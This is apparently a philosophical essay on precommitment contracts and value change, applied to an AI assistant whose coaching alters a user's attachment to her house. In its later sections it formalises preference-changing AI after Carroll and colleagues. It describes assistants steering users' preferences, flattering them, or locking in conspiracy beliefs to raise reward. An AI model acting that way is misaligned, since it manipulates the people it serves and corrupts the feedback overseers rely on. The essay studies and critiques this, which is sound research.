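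Her diagnosis alone would not justify this. Schelling mentions a man who admits only when drunk that he despises his family. Suppose Nadia has wanted to be rid of the house for years but, to avoid hurting her brother, says so only when she is manic. Her request might then express her values better than the instruction did, even though she is ill. The assistant could still have good reason to wait until she is well, but it could no longer claim that the instruction represented her values.

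If Nadia has dementia and can no longer understand why the house mattered, that value may also still be hers, although Franklin-Hall would weigh it against what she cares about now. The criterion gives the opposite result for coached Nadia, and Parfit's story of the young Russian socialist shows why.

### Parfit's Russian nobleman

The nobleman made his wife promise to refuse if he ever tried to take back his gift of land to the peasants. In middle age he no longer holds his old ideals, and he asks her to release him.

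Parfit compares this with a promise never to give a friend cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend's begging does not cancel the promise, because addiction clouds his judgment. Odysseus cannot release his crew either, since he is under extraordinary temptation. But nothing clouds the nobleman's judgment in middle age. Parfit thinks most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from any promise made to him. If the wife accepts this, she can think herself bound only if the man now asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised. She would then be like someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children, in that nobody is left who could release her.

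Parfit thinks this is partly a truth about her feelings. She loves the young man she married, and she would feel she was betraying that young man if she did what her cynical husband asks. Parfit admits that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, so people could talk this way insincerely. For example, a man who robbed a bank this morning could blame his past self, but that would not excuse him.

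Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out a serious problem with the wife's reasoning. Parfit is sympathetic to the idea that a promise can commit only the self who makes it. But if the middle-aged husband is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the inheritance, because it belonged to someone else. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so she may not be bound by her younger self's promise. Beck adds that if the husband's change of politics amounts to a death, the wife is now a widow.

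Someone could reply that the change is only a matter of degree. Beck answers that the husband then keeps some of his old memories, traits and projects, and with them some right to release her. I find it hard to see how the wife could accept the part of Parfit's view that binds her but reject the part that frees her husband.

Franklin-Hall's criterion gives a simpler answer: the wife may consent. The nobleman can still understand socialism and remember why it moved him. His ideals seem to have faded without his deliberately rejecting them, but Franklin-Hall counts that as revision too, provided the person could have reflected on his ideals as they faded. The old ideals are therefore no longer his, and his present request expresses his present values better than the old document does.

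But if he still believed that the land belonged with the peasants and wanted it back only to pay his gambling debts, he would be in much the same position as the smoker, and his wife could hold him to his word. So under this criterion people can bind themselves against weakness but not against a real change of conviction. That is a serious drawback for the young nobleman, who feared a change of conviction more than anything.

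Coached Nadia resembles the nobleman who has lost his ideals. She understands why she once wanted to keep the house, so she is answerable for no longer caring, and the assistant should help her. But the nobleman's wife did not talk him out of socialism. If she had mocked his politics for twenty years because she wanted the estates, few people would think it enough that he could explain his change of mind. Franklin-Hall mentions freedom from manipulation as a possible further condition for authentic values but sets it aside.

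### Overruling someone who still has capacity

When Nadia is manic, she probably lacks capacity, which makes it easier to overrule her. But many people who want Ulysses contracts would need them to take effect earlier, while they could still pass a capacity test. In *Reviving Ulysses Contracts*, Spellecy (2003) reports the standard objection that overriding a legally competent patient's present request in favor of a past one is unjustifiable strong paternalism.

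Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, defend enforcement in one such situation. They retell the story of Lucy, a microbiology professor with schizophrenia, who does well on medication until she decides she has been well long enough to stop taking it. She grows distrustful, then paranoid, and ends up on the streets until the police bring her to an emergency room. They call the stage between remission and relapse "spiraling". Treatment at this stage may prevent the relapse, but a spiraling patient can often pass the test and refuse treatment.

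They give four arguments, which they want readers to take together:

- Capacity comes in degrees. Lucy may pass the test while spiraling and still be less capable than she was when she signed. Doctors could compare the two levels, or demand a higher level than usual from someone who has signed a contract.
- The contract protects what she finds most meaningful in her life, such as her work and her relationships.
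- The interference is temporary. If a man is walking towards a damaged bridge and nobody can shout to him, a bystander may hold him back until it is clear that he knows about the damage. Doctors may likewise treat Lucy until she is stable, and then let her cancel the contract if she wants to.
- Doctors have a duty of care to a vulnerable patient who foresaw this situation and asked for help. Leaving her to relapse could be neglect, and as wrong as actively harming her.

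They imagine Ulysses passing a capacity test at the mast to show that such a test can miss the problem. He knows that everyone who tried to reach the Sirens has died. He says this only proves the attempt is risky, and he would die happy trying to be the first to succeed. He passes because he understands the facts, reasons from them and states a decision, but he is still under a spell.

The example is persuasive because the reader already knows about the spell, but a psychiatrist facing Lucy has no such knowledge. The argument from degrees would also apply to too many cases on its own, since almost everyone reasons better on some days than on others, and nobody thinks that a rested person may generally overrule the same person when tired. Standing and Lawlor need Lucy's history of relapses, and a treatment that works, to explain why her case is special.

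They also need a way to recognize a real change of mind. They compare two cases involving a patient called Jack. In one, he makes an appointment with his psychiatrist to cancel his contract and explains why. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend says that he has stopped taking his medication, and he insists that he is fine. They argue that someone who had really changed his mind would usually have tried to cancel before the crisis. They would have a professional investigate whether the patient has rationally reconsidered his plan, without judging the decision he reached, an idea they borrow from Spellecy.

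The timing of a cancellation is useful evidence, and an assistant could easily record it. The other signs Standing and Lawlor propose are less reliable. They would count it against a patient if his desires clash with his fundamental plans for the future, but a real change of mind might produce that clash too. Their proposal could also fail to hold Lucy to her contract. She decides to stop her medication when she feels well, and they would let her cancel if she made an appointment first. They also accept that doctors will occasionally treat someone who really has changed their mind, and consider the risk small enough to justify.

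### The case against contracts in borderline personality disorder

People with borderline personality disorder have rapid mood changes and often harm themselves in a crisis. Some who arrive at emergency units in Stockholm agree to be admitted only if the doctors detain them, because they do not trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses later. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth argue that doctors should refuse.

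These patients generally have capacity, even in a crisis. Lundahl and her colleagues hold that doctors should treat someone whose capacity is slightly reduced as having it, and that an assessment should not depend on what happens if the patient gets her way. This rules out the kind of higher threshold that Standing and Lawlor suggest. Although the patient asked for the coercion, the staff will be restraining or medicating a person who now objects and is able to decide.

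They also reject the claim that the contract represents her authentic self. People change, and if a new desire could never be as authentic as an old one, a patient would become "a prisoner of her previous self". They suspect that observers call a desire inauthentic because they dislike its results, so that "the tail of consequence wags the dog of authenticity". Franklin-Hall could reply that his criterion is whether the person can still understand her old value, not whether her new one is harmful. But whoever has to apply that criterion in an emergency room will find it hard to ignore the danger.

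Much of their case concerns whether detention helps. They cite clinical guidelines that advise against long hospital stays for these patients, and research linking the use of crisis services to later suicide risk. When staff take over, a patient also loses the chance to learn to cope with the next crisis. Detention may mainly protect the doctor, whom managers will question if a patient goes home and dies. They acknowledge that the studies of hospital use did not examine compulsory care for this group specifically, and that nobody knows whether a single night's detention causes all the same harms.

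Part of the disagreement with Standing and Lawlor is therefore about medicine. Lucy's medication works, and a hospital bed may not help someone with borderline personality disorder. Lundahl and her colleagues take no position on other diagnoses, and allow that a contract may suit manic episodes in which the patient loses capacity. But the two sides would still disagree about a spiraling patient whose capacity is in doubt, because Standing and Lawlor would enforce the contract and Lundahl and her colleagues would let the patient go.

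### Conditions for a valid contract

Even writers who disagree about particular patients want similar protections, and five of them matter for Nadia.

The person should foresee the situation and specify what will trigger the contract. Standing and Lawlor want the patient to write down the signs of relapse, who may step in, and what they may do. They would also require that patients have relapsed before and commit themselves only to a treatment they have tried and found effective. Standing and Lawlor admit that this may seem unfair to people who fear a first relapse, but think it necessary for safety.

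Someone other than the two parties should check the contract. Standing and Lawlor propose that a trustworthy third party help draft it and that a medical-legal body approve it. Schelling also wants an inspection when the contract is enforced. For example, if a man who has had himself locked up to quit smoking starts screaming, someone should find out whether he is screaming for cigarettes or for another reason.

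Enforcement should have a time limit, and the person should have a way out. Standing and Lawlor agree with John Stuart Mill that the state should not enforce agreements that permanently give up future liberty, such as selling oneself into slavery. Their patients can revoke a contract whenever they are well, and can list in advance the circumstances when others should set it aside, such as a level of physical restraint they would not accept. Schelling worries about a man who has bound himself never to smoke and then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well enjoy it. He recognizes that it would be hard to design a way out for this man that others could not use simply to escape their vows.

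Manic Nadia could meet all five conditions. Coached Nadia cannot meet the condition about experience, because she has never been through this change and will not go through it again. She could specify a trigger of sorts, such as any request to sell, but she could not describe the state of mind behind it, and no first symptom would appear during the year of conversations. She could have an independent judge, as long as it is not the assistant that coached her. The judge could examine the assistant's influence on her, but there would be no illness to wait out.

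A time limit and a way out work for Lucy because she recovers and can then decide about the contract with a clear head. After an irreversible change, only the later self can decide. If Nadia may cancel once the limit expires, the contract only delays the sale, and if she may never cancel, it is the kind of permanent agreement that Mill rejected. Dementia raises the same difficulty, so defenders of dementia directives rely on the loss of capacity instead.

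A delay could still be useful. The bystander at the bridge holds the man back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. Nadia could authorize her assistant to wait two months before helping with any sale, and to have someone she trusts review the year's conversations with her in the meantime. If she still wanted to sell after that, the assistant would have to help her.

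## Arguments about approval that comes after the change

Suppose the two months pass, and the friend who reviewed the conversations asks Nadia whether she minds having changed so much. She says she is glad. She sleeps well, she has plans for the money, and she feels a little sorry for her earlier self, who said "never".

Nadia's answer is decent evidence that her life is going well. It matters less for her authority to sell the house, because a competent adult may sell a house even if she expects to miss it. It is harder to tell what her answer shows about the assistant, because the coaching helped give her the values by which she now judges it.

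### What people cannot know beforehand

In *Whose Preferences?*, a short 2020 commentary, Paul counts parenthood, fighting in a war, gaining sight after lifelong blindness, and religious conversion as transformative experiences. People cannot know in advance what these experiences will be like for them, and the experiences change what they care about.

Both features interfere with the textbook way of deciding, in which a person estimates how good each outcome would be, multiplies that by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul thinks that people who do not know what an outcome is like cannot say how good it would be for them. Someone who could say would still have to choose between her current values and the ones she will have afterwards.

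Paul doubts that any deeper preference could settle that choice for her. In Paul's example, Mrs. Black wanted no life-prolonging treatment if she ever stopped recognizing her family. Now she has dementia and does not recognize them, but she is content and wants the treatment. Paul concludes that "there is no temporally neutral fact about what the individual prefers". Her relatives can say what she preferred then and what she prefers now, but they should not expect to learn from her directive what she really wants. If Paul is right, Nadia's assistant cannot settle the matter by appealing to a deeper preference either.

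Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, thinks Paul exaggerates how little people can know before a transformative experience. A childless person can ask parents who resemble her, and she can at least tell that having a child will be better than being boiled in oil, so she has a rough idea of its value. Chang also thinks that how an experience feels is only part of what people choose. When Mike May regained partial sight after 43 years of blindness, he could learn new skills and share a sunset with his wife, and these mattered as well as the sensation of seeing. Nadia could likewise have known a fair amount about life without the house, such as how much money she would have and how far away her brother would be, but she was less able to foresee that she would stop caring.

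Chang points out that ordinary decision theory already has a default for changing preferences. People can act on the preferences they have when they choose, after taking into account what they know about their future ones. By this default, Nadia would keep the house if she chose before the coaching and sell it if she chose afterwards. That may be good enough for a person making her own decisions, but an assistant with instructions from both times would still need a way to rank them.

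### Glad either way

Governments face a similar problem when they influence people's choices. A nudge presents options in a way that makes people more likely to choose one without removing the others, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a cafeteria menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, said they should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) treats people's own judgments as a good but imperfect test of their welfare, and asks whether the judgments that count are the ones people make before the nudge or after it.

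Timing matters little for a cafeteria menu, because someone who wanted to be healthy before lunch usually still wants to be healthy after it. But Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test has no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with their choice either way. Nadia's case can be like this. The table uses invented numbers for how much she values each life at each time.

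| | Life with the house | Life without the house |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia before any coaching | 60 | 40 |
| Nadia after a year without coaching | 60 | 40 |
| Nadia after a year of coaching | 30 | 80 |

If she declines the coaching and keeps the house, she will approve of that a year later, by 60 to 40. If she accepts the coaching and sells, she will approve of that too, by 80 to 30. Her later approval cannot show which option she should have taken, because she would have approved of either.

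Paul and Sunstein allow that a direct comparison of welfare might break such ties, but they acknowledge serious questions about whether such lives can be compared at all. The scores of 80 and 60 in the table show that coaching is better only if Nadia means the same thing by a point on the scale before and after a year that changed what she values.

Later approval can even favor a choice that was plainly a mistake. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, retells a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there will be no such risk. If she does not wait, she will love her child, would not swap that child for any other, and will sincerely be glad she did not wait. But her later gladness is a bad reason not to wait. People become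 attached to what they end up with, so Nadia may become attached to a new flat whether or not she was right to move.

### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Pettigrew shows that asking people before the change as well as after it can fail too. He imagines someone who values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. After adopting, the same person values the two lives at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, so the adoption passes a test based only on which life he prefers. But he now values his life at 12, whereas he would have gone on valuing it at 120 if he had not adopted.

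Pettigrew's solution is to count how much each self values a life, as well as which life it prefers. He thinks a person decides on behalf of all her past, present and future selves, much as the head of a group chooses for members who disagree. She should give each self a weight, multiply the value each self places on a possible life by that self's weight, and add up the results.

Suppose that before the coaching, Nadia gives 3/4 of the weight to her earlier self and 1/4 to her later self. Accepting the coaching and selling the house then scores 3/4 × 40 + 1/4 × 80 = 50. Declining and keeping the house scores 60 whatever the weights, because her values never change if she declines. With these weights, she should decline. If she reverses them, accepting scores 1/4 × 40 + 3/4 × 80 = 70, and she should accept. At equal weights, both options score 60.

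The result therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew gives people a lot of freedom in setting them. Every self should get some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve more, and so may a future self whom the decision especially affects. Beyond that, people may give less weight to selves they barely recognize, or weight all selves equally. If Nadia's earlier self went without holidays for twenty years to pay for the house, coached Nadia may owe that self more consideration than she wants to give.

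On this account, a nudge is legitimate only if the person's weighted values favor it both before and after it happens. If Nadia always gives three quarters of the weight to her current self, the coaching fails beforehand, by 50 to 60, and passes afterwards, by 70 to 60. It therefore fails overall, even though she is glad of it afterwards.

That result concerns whether someone should have steered her into the coaching. By the time she asks to sell, the coaching is over, and the alternative is to keep a house she no longer cares about. Pettigrew's method can be extended to this later choice. Suppose the earlier self gets 60 percent of the weight. The coaching then looks like a mistake, because the coached life scores 56 and the life she could have had without it scores 60. But selling now scores 56, while keeping the house scores only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48. Keeping the house scores higher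 only if the earlier self gets more than about 71 percent of the weight. So the assistant may be right to help her sell even if it was wrong to change her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections Paul makes to Pettigrew's method. The first is that it treats a person's future selves like other people, although she wanted to know how to choose for herself. The second is that it requires comparing how strongly different selves value things, which research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests is difficult. Pettigrew has proposed a way to put the different selves' values on the same scale, but the encyclopedia leaves open whether it works.

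Another difficulty is that strong enough enthusiasm after a change can outweigh reluctance before it, which matters more when someone else is causing the change. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person values life without children at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same three-to-one weights, parenthood wins by 38 to 12, and Pettigrew accepts that a government could legitimately nudge this person to adopt. If the coaching had left Nadia valuing life without the house at 200 instead of 80, it would have passed her test beforehand too, because 3/4 × 40 + 1/4 × 200 = 80, against 60 for declining. So the better an assistant is at making people enthusiastic, the more easily its coaching will pass the test.

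Pettigrew guards against this mainly by requiring that the weights be the person's own. A nudger has to find out what weights the person uses or, if she has never set any, have strong evidence of how she would set them. He admits that such knowledge is hard to get.

### Choices that make the person

In most of these examples, the change comes after the choice. A person adopts a child, and living with the child changes him. Chang calls such choices event-based and thinks that in other cases the choice itself changes the person. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up a wealthy life to volunteer in a war zone may become a different sort of person by making that choice, before she leaves.

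Chang explains this through choices that the reasons people already have do not settle. In a choice between two very different careers, for example, neither may be better than the other, yet they may not be equally good either, so tossing a coin would be odd. Chang says that such options are on a par, and that a person can create a new reason for one of them by committing herself to it. Commitment cannot make every choice reasonable. If a new toy would be bad for a child, a parent does not make buying it right by committing to satisfy the child's every wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the idea that people can create reasons by an act of will is controversial.

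Nadia's old instruction may have been a commitment in Chang's sense. Perhaps keeping the house and selling it were on a par for her, and by saying "never" she made herself someone who keeps the family house. If so, her later gladness does not show that she made a mistake, because there was no correct answer. But Chang's account does not make the earlier commitment permanent. If the options are still on a par, coached Nadia can commit herself to a life somewhere else.

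It is less clear that she has done so. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) follows Chang in contrasting commitment with drifting, in which people take an option without endorsing anything about it. A year of small conversations can easily produce drift. Nadia may never have decided to become someone who doesn't care about the house, and may only have noticed one day that she didn't. Her friend's question gives her an occasion to decide. An assistant that watched only her behavior would struggle to tell the difference because, as Villiger points out, a person who has committed to an option acts just like one who preferred it all along.

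### Approval that the influencer produced

When P recovers from a manic episode and thanks his psychiatrists for treating him, he judges them by values he held before the episode. The psychiatrists did not give him those values, so his thanks are good evidence that they served him well. Nadia's thanks to her assistant are weaker evidence, because she might have thanked it whatever it did.

Suppose, for illustration, that honest coaching leaves 95 percent of people glad, and coaching that steers them toward a sale to earn a commission leaves 90 percent glad. If the two kinds are equally likely at the outset, learning that Nadia is glad raises the chance that her coaching was honest from 50 percent to just over 51 percent. Learning that she is unhappy lowers it to about 33 percent. Regret is therefore much stronger evidence than gladness when the influencer is good at producing gladness.

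The company that makes the assistant should be especially reluctant to rely on such approval. It would learn little from surveys of satisfied users about whether its product had treated them fairly, and training the assistant to increase their satisfaction could make matters worse. Kanwal and Tran propose, among other conditions, judging a course of interaction by the preferences the person has at the end of it. An assistant could meet that one condition by changing those preferences. Courts have a related worry about people who give property to advisers they depend on.

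The assistant still has to consider what Nadia wants. Her gladness is weak evidence that the assistant acted well, but her request doesn't need to be evidence of that to matter.

### When a change in values is legitimate

If approval afterwards cannot show that a change was fair, the change itself needs examining. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper by Ammann, argues that people's values are malleable, that some ways of changing them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to change them. The essay sequence *The Value Change Problem* describes how an AI system can go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. An assistant could therefore also wrong Nadia by repeatedly steering her back to her old attachment.

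Legitimacy here concerns how a change happens, and Ammann suggests that it depends on how far people determine the change themselves. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly separates permissible changes in preference from manipulation. These distinctions seem right, but an assistant would need more definite criteria.

One possible requirement is disclosure, which would catch influence that depends on secrecy. Before the coaching moved from sleep to the rest of her life, the assistant could have told Nadia that such conversations often change what people care about, and whether its maker earns anything from house sales. Pettigrew notes that many nudges work only if people do not notice them, since someone who knows why the salad comes first may order the chips out of contrariness. But Nadia could know about the commission and still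 give way after the fortieth mention of how much the house costs to heat. Disclosure also does little about effects that nobody foresaw.

A stricter criterion would require the change to come about through reasons the person could examine. Villiger describes how a film service can make its predictions come true without learning anything more about a viewer. It keeps recommending one kind of film until the viewer comes to like that kind through repeated exposure, which gives them no reasons they could examine. Villiger has a more favorable view of advice from a language model, provided the user adopts a consideration from its text after thinking it over. Someone who merely goes along with the recommendation would not meet the criterion. This criterion would protect Nadia from being worn down, though an assistant could still mislead her by presenting only the true and sensible reasons that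 favor selling. It is also too strict as a general rule, because parents usually come to love their children by looking after them rather than by being persuaded with reasons.

A chance to stop would help with gradual changes, depending on what the assistant asks. Suppose the value Nadia places on the house falls from 60 to 30 over twelve months, and every month the assistant asks whether she is comfortable with how things have gone since they last spoke. She may say yes twelve times, because each month has already changed her a little by the time she answers, even though in January she would have been horrified by how little she values the house in December. It would be better to show her in June what she said in January and ask whether she wants to go on.

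The most promising candidate is the earlier self's approval of the process, rather than of its result. Before the coaching, Nadia would not have approved of selling the house, but she might have agreed to talk honestly about her life and see where that led. Her agreement would be better evidence than her later gladness, since the coaching could not yet have affected it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) makes a similar point about systems that recommend films or news. Users often consent to having their tastes changed, so a system that never changed them would also fail to respect what users want. Recommender systems should therefore learn users' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences.

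Paul's argument about Mrs. Black is a serious problem for this proposal. If no higher-order preference stays the same through a transformative change, Nadia's views about acceptable influence may change along with her views about the house. Her earlier consent would then represent only her earlier self. That consent may be enough for judging the assistant's conduct, because anyone who sets out to change a person needs permission from the person who exists at the time, but it would not show that her earlier self should still control the house.

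The permission also has to cover the change that happened. When Nadia asked for help with sleep and work, she did not obviously agree to a year of questions about what she wanted from life. Her instruction "never help me sell, even if I ask" can also express a meta-preference. If she meant that no one should loosen her attachment to the house, she had refused permission for the change that followed.

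### Teachers and friends

Someone could object that these standards would condemn most of the influences that make people who they are. Teachers shape the tastes by which their pupils later judge their schooling. Friends change each other for decades and are usually glad of it. If approval from people one has influenced is worthless, a grateful former student has no better evidence than Nadia has.

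Part of the answer is that students often wanted to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which people pursue something whose value they only dimly grasp at first. Someone who takes a wine course cannot yet taste what the teacher tastes, but hopes to. When she later says she is glad, she is approving of a change she had already hoped for, whereas Nadia had hoped to sleep better.

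Gratitude to a school is also weaker evidence than it looks. The encyclopedia reports Jennifer Morton's argument that students who enter elite universities with no wish to protect the elite can graduate as members of it, with an interest in keeping things as they are. They will probably speak well of their education, but their word shouldn't be the only evidence of what the university did to them.

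Pettigrew gives a further reason to treat some influencers differently, which is their power. Families, friends and the media all shape people's goals, so many liberal philosophers ask only that people endorse their goals after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them. A person whom the government nudged into parenthood may meet that standard. Pettigrew still thinks the nudge is wrong if the person was undecided and would otherwise have decided against having children, because of the power the government holds. He compares such nudges to party political propaganda in schools. A friend who talks Nadia out of loving her house is only one of the friends who influence her. A company whose assistant coaches millions of people and also handles their money is more like the government in Pettigrew's example.

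Nadia also asked the assistant to restrain her, which people rarely ask of teachers or friends, and it then influenced her. It is like a friend who holds her car keys while pouring her drinks. If she told him she was enjoying the evening, that would be little reassurance that he was doing what she had asked.

### What an assistant could tell her in advance

Most of these criteria would work better if Nadia knew beforehand what the coaching might do to her. Villiger examines how much of this knowledge AI could provide. He assumes an unbiased system that draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, so the limits he finds are not just faults of current models.

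Such a system can find options Nadia missed, like letting the house to a cousin, and estimate how likely various outcomes are. It can also ask questions that help her work out what she thinks. If there were records of enough people in similar coaching, it could tell her how many lost interest in something they had sworn to keep.

Villiger thinks an AI system could not tell a person how much the changed life would be worth to her. Other people's ratings do not translate neatly into hers, because nobody knows whether her "rather liked" matches theirs. Their choices do not help either, since they also chose without knowing what would be best for them. Some bioethicists have proposed predictors that draw on a person's own emails and posts. Villiger replies that such a predictor has to rely either on what similar people thought of the outcome, which would reflect their values rather than hers,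 or on patterns in her own past, which did not include the outcome.

Chang would probably find this too demanding, since testimony from similar people can give a rough value, and that is often all anyone has. A rough forecast would have been useful to Nadia. If she had learned that many people in this kind of coaching stop caring about their old homes, she could have said whether her instruction was meant for that possibility, even without knowing what not caring feels like.

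Villiger also considers letting people talk to a simulation of their transformed selves, but doubts that this would make the future self less alien than talking to someone who has been through the change would. A research brief in the UCLA Anderson Review, on an experiment in which people met AI-generated versions of their future selves, warns that showing someone a single future self can steer the decision. Showing Nadia only a cheerful version of herself in a new flat would already be coaching her.

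Villiger argues that how much present preferences should count against future ones is a normative question, which AI cannot answer through prediction. An assistant could in principle fill in every number in Nadia's table correctly and still not know whether her earlier self should get a quarter of the weight or three quarters. It could ask her before the coaching starts and keep her answer where she and her friend can both read it later.

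## Formal models of an AI that can change what a person wants

Anyone who trains an AI assistant decides, knowingly or not, whose evaluation of its behavior counts. Training makes behavior that scored well more likely, and the scores come from people as they were at a particular time. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues asked what happens if the assistant can change those people. Earlier researchers had acknowledged that preferences change, but Carroll and colleagues found only limited attempts to stop treating them as fixed, partly because the field lacked a clear formal language, which they set out to provide.

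The paper opens with a commitment made by Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food. Nothing suggests that she has lost decision-making capacity, so she is in the same position as coached Nadia.

The paper then adds a reason for Alice's change of mind. The assistant's developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly without guilt and really is satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. The assistant is doing what its training rewarded, so this is not a malfunction.

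### A model with more than one judge

The standard model of a system that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in (S), the actions open to the system (A), the probability that an action leads from one state to another (T), and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in state s and ending up in s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

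Nobody's tastes can change in this model, because it has only one reward function. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a set Θ of "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ covers everything about a person that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Two other parts of the model change as a result:

- The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to a new state of the world s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. The AI can therefore change the person as well as the world.
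- Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ).

Any version of the person can score any step, including steps that a different version lives through. For example, Nadia before the coaching can score a year that coached Nadia spends in a flat, and the two may score it differently.

The model is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reachable θ, meaning every version of the person that some policy could bring about. Someone then has to choose an objective, a rule that combines the different versions' scores into one total, because the mathematics doesn't determine which rule to use. Carroll and colleagues prove that the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again once the objective is chosen.

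They also assume that the AI knows every version's scores and how each action would change the person. No real assistant knows this much, but the assumption strengthens their results because the remaining difficulties can't be due to the AI's lack of knowledge.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one model, Bob does not naturally believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores doing nothing at +10 and showing the content at −100, while Bob the believer scores them at −100 and +100. Natural Bob would not want to be shown the content even if he became a believer, and the believer would want to be shown it even if he stopped believing, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

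Real-time reward scores each step by what Bob wants at that step. Initial reward scores every step by what he wants at the start, and final reward scores every step by what he wants at the end. If the AI never influences him, all three give the same total, because what he wants never changes.

| Steps | Never influence (any of the three) | Always influence, real-time reward | Always influence, initial reward | Always influence, final reward |
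|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Under real-time reward, influencing Bob scores −100 in the first step, because he is not yet a believer, and 100 in each later step. The total over H steps is 100H − 200, compared with 10H for leaving him alone, so influence scores lower for up to two steps and higher from three onward. Under final reward, influence scores higher even over one step, because Bob, now a believer, scores the step that converted him.

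Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommender systems that learn from clicks, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare final reward to the common method of training chatbots on which finished answers people prefer, and suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter people.

Making the −100 penalty grow with the horizon, to reflect how bad becoming a believer is for Bob, would not fix real-time reward, because the believer could raise his numbers too and neither would have a reason to stop. Bigger numbers would not fix a second problem either. Suppose a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before a change, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 after it. Both versions prefer that the AI do nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI would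 change this person against the wishes of both versions because the later one gives everything a higher score.

### Why serving the earlier self can also do harm

Initial reward protects Bob if the AI learns his preferences while he is in his natural state. If he is already a believer when the AI learns them, the best policy is to show him conspiracy content forever, and to convert him again if he drifts back to his natural state, because only the believer's scores count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the AI's record of his preferences from time to time may not help, because if the AI has kept Bob a believer, he will ask to stay one.

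An AI that ignores a person's later preferences can still have reason to change them, as an example adapted from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He has not pursued it, though his assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will dislike it. Under initial reward, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, because he rated that life highly before he began it. Once he is a poet, he rates it at −10 per step, and different numbers could make him arbitrarily miserable.

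An assistant that enforces a commitment could do the same. If it serves only the person as she was when she gave the instruction, it has no reason to stop when following that instruction turns her into someone who suffers from it.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, several of which resemble ones other researchers had used. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob, who starts in his natural state, and for Derek.

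| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leave alone | Encourage |
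| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the AI does not affect how they change | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable version | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Natural shifts reward depends on the inaction baseline, or how the person would have developed if the AI had done nothing. It allows ordinary growth but gives the wrong result for Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious without the AI. Constrained real-time reward gets both cases right, but it forbids the AI from influencing how the person develops at all, which would rule out acting as a good tutor or therapist.

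Under myopic reward, an AI has no reason to change someone for the sake of later gains. It can still benefit from influence that works immediately, such as a clickbait headline that gets a click but later loses the reader's trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon can make slower kinds of influence worthwhile, such as getting someone addicted. Privileged reward works well if someone picks the right version of the person, which is the choice Alice's assistant faces.

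### Acting only if every version agrees

ParetoUD, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability, is the paper's own proposal. EU(π; θ) is the total score that version θ of the person expects from policy π. A policy is unambiguously desirable if EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every reachable θ, meaning that no version of the person the AI could bring about would rather it had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI must choose a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for all the rest.

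The rule permits some influence. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher disagree about which career is best, but they all think that staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career, even though this changes what Taylor wants.

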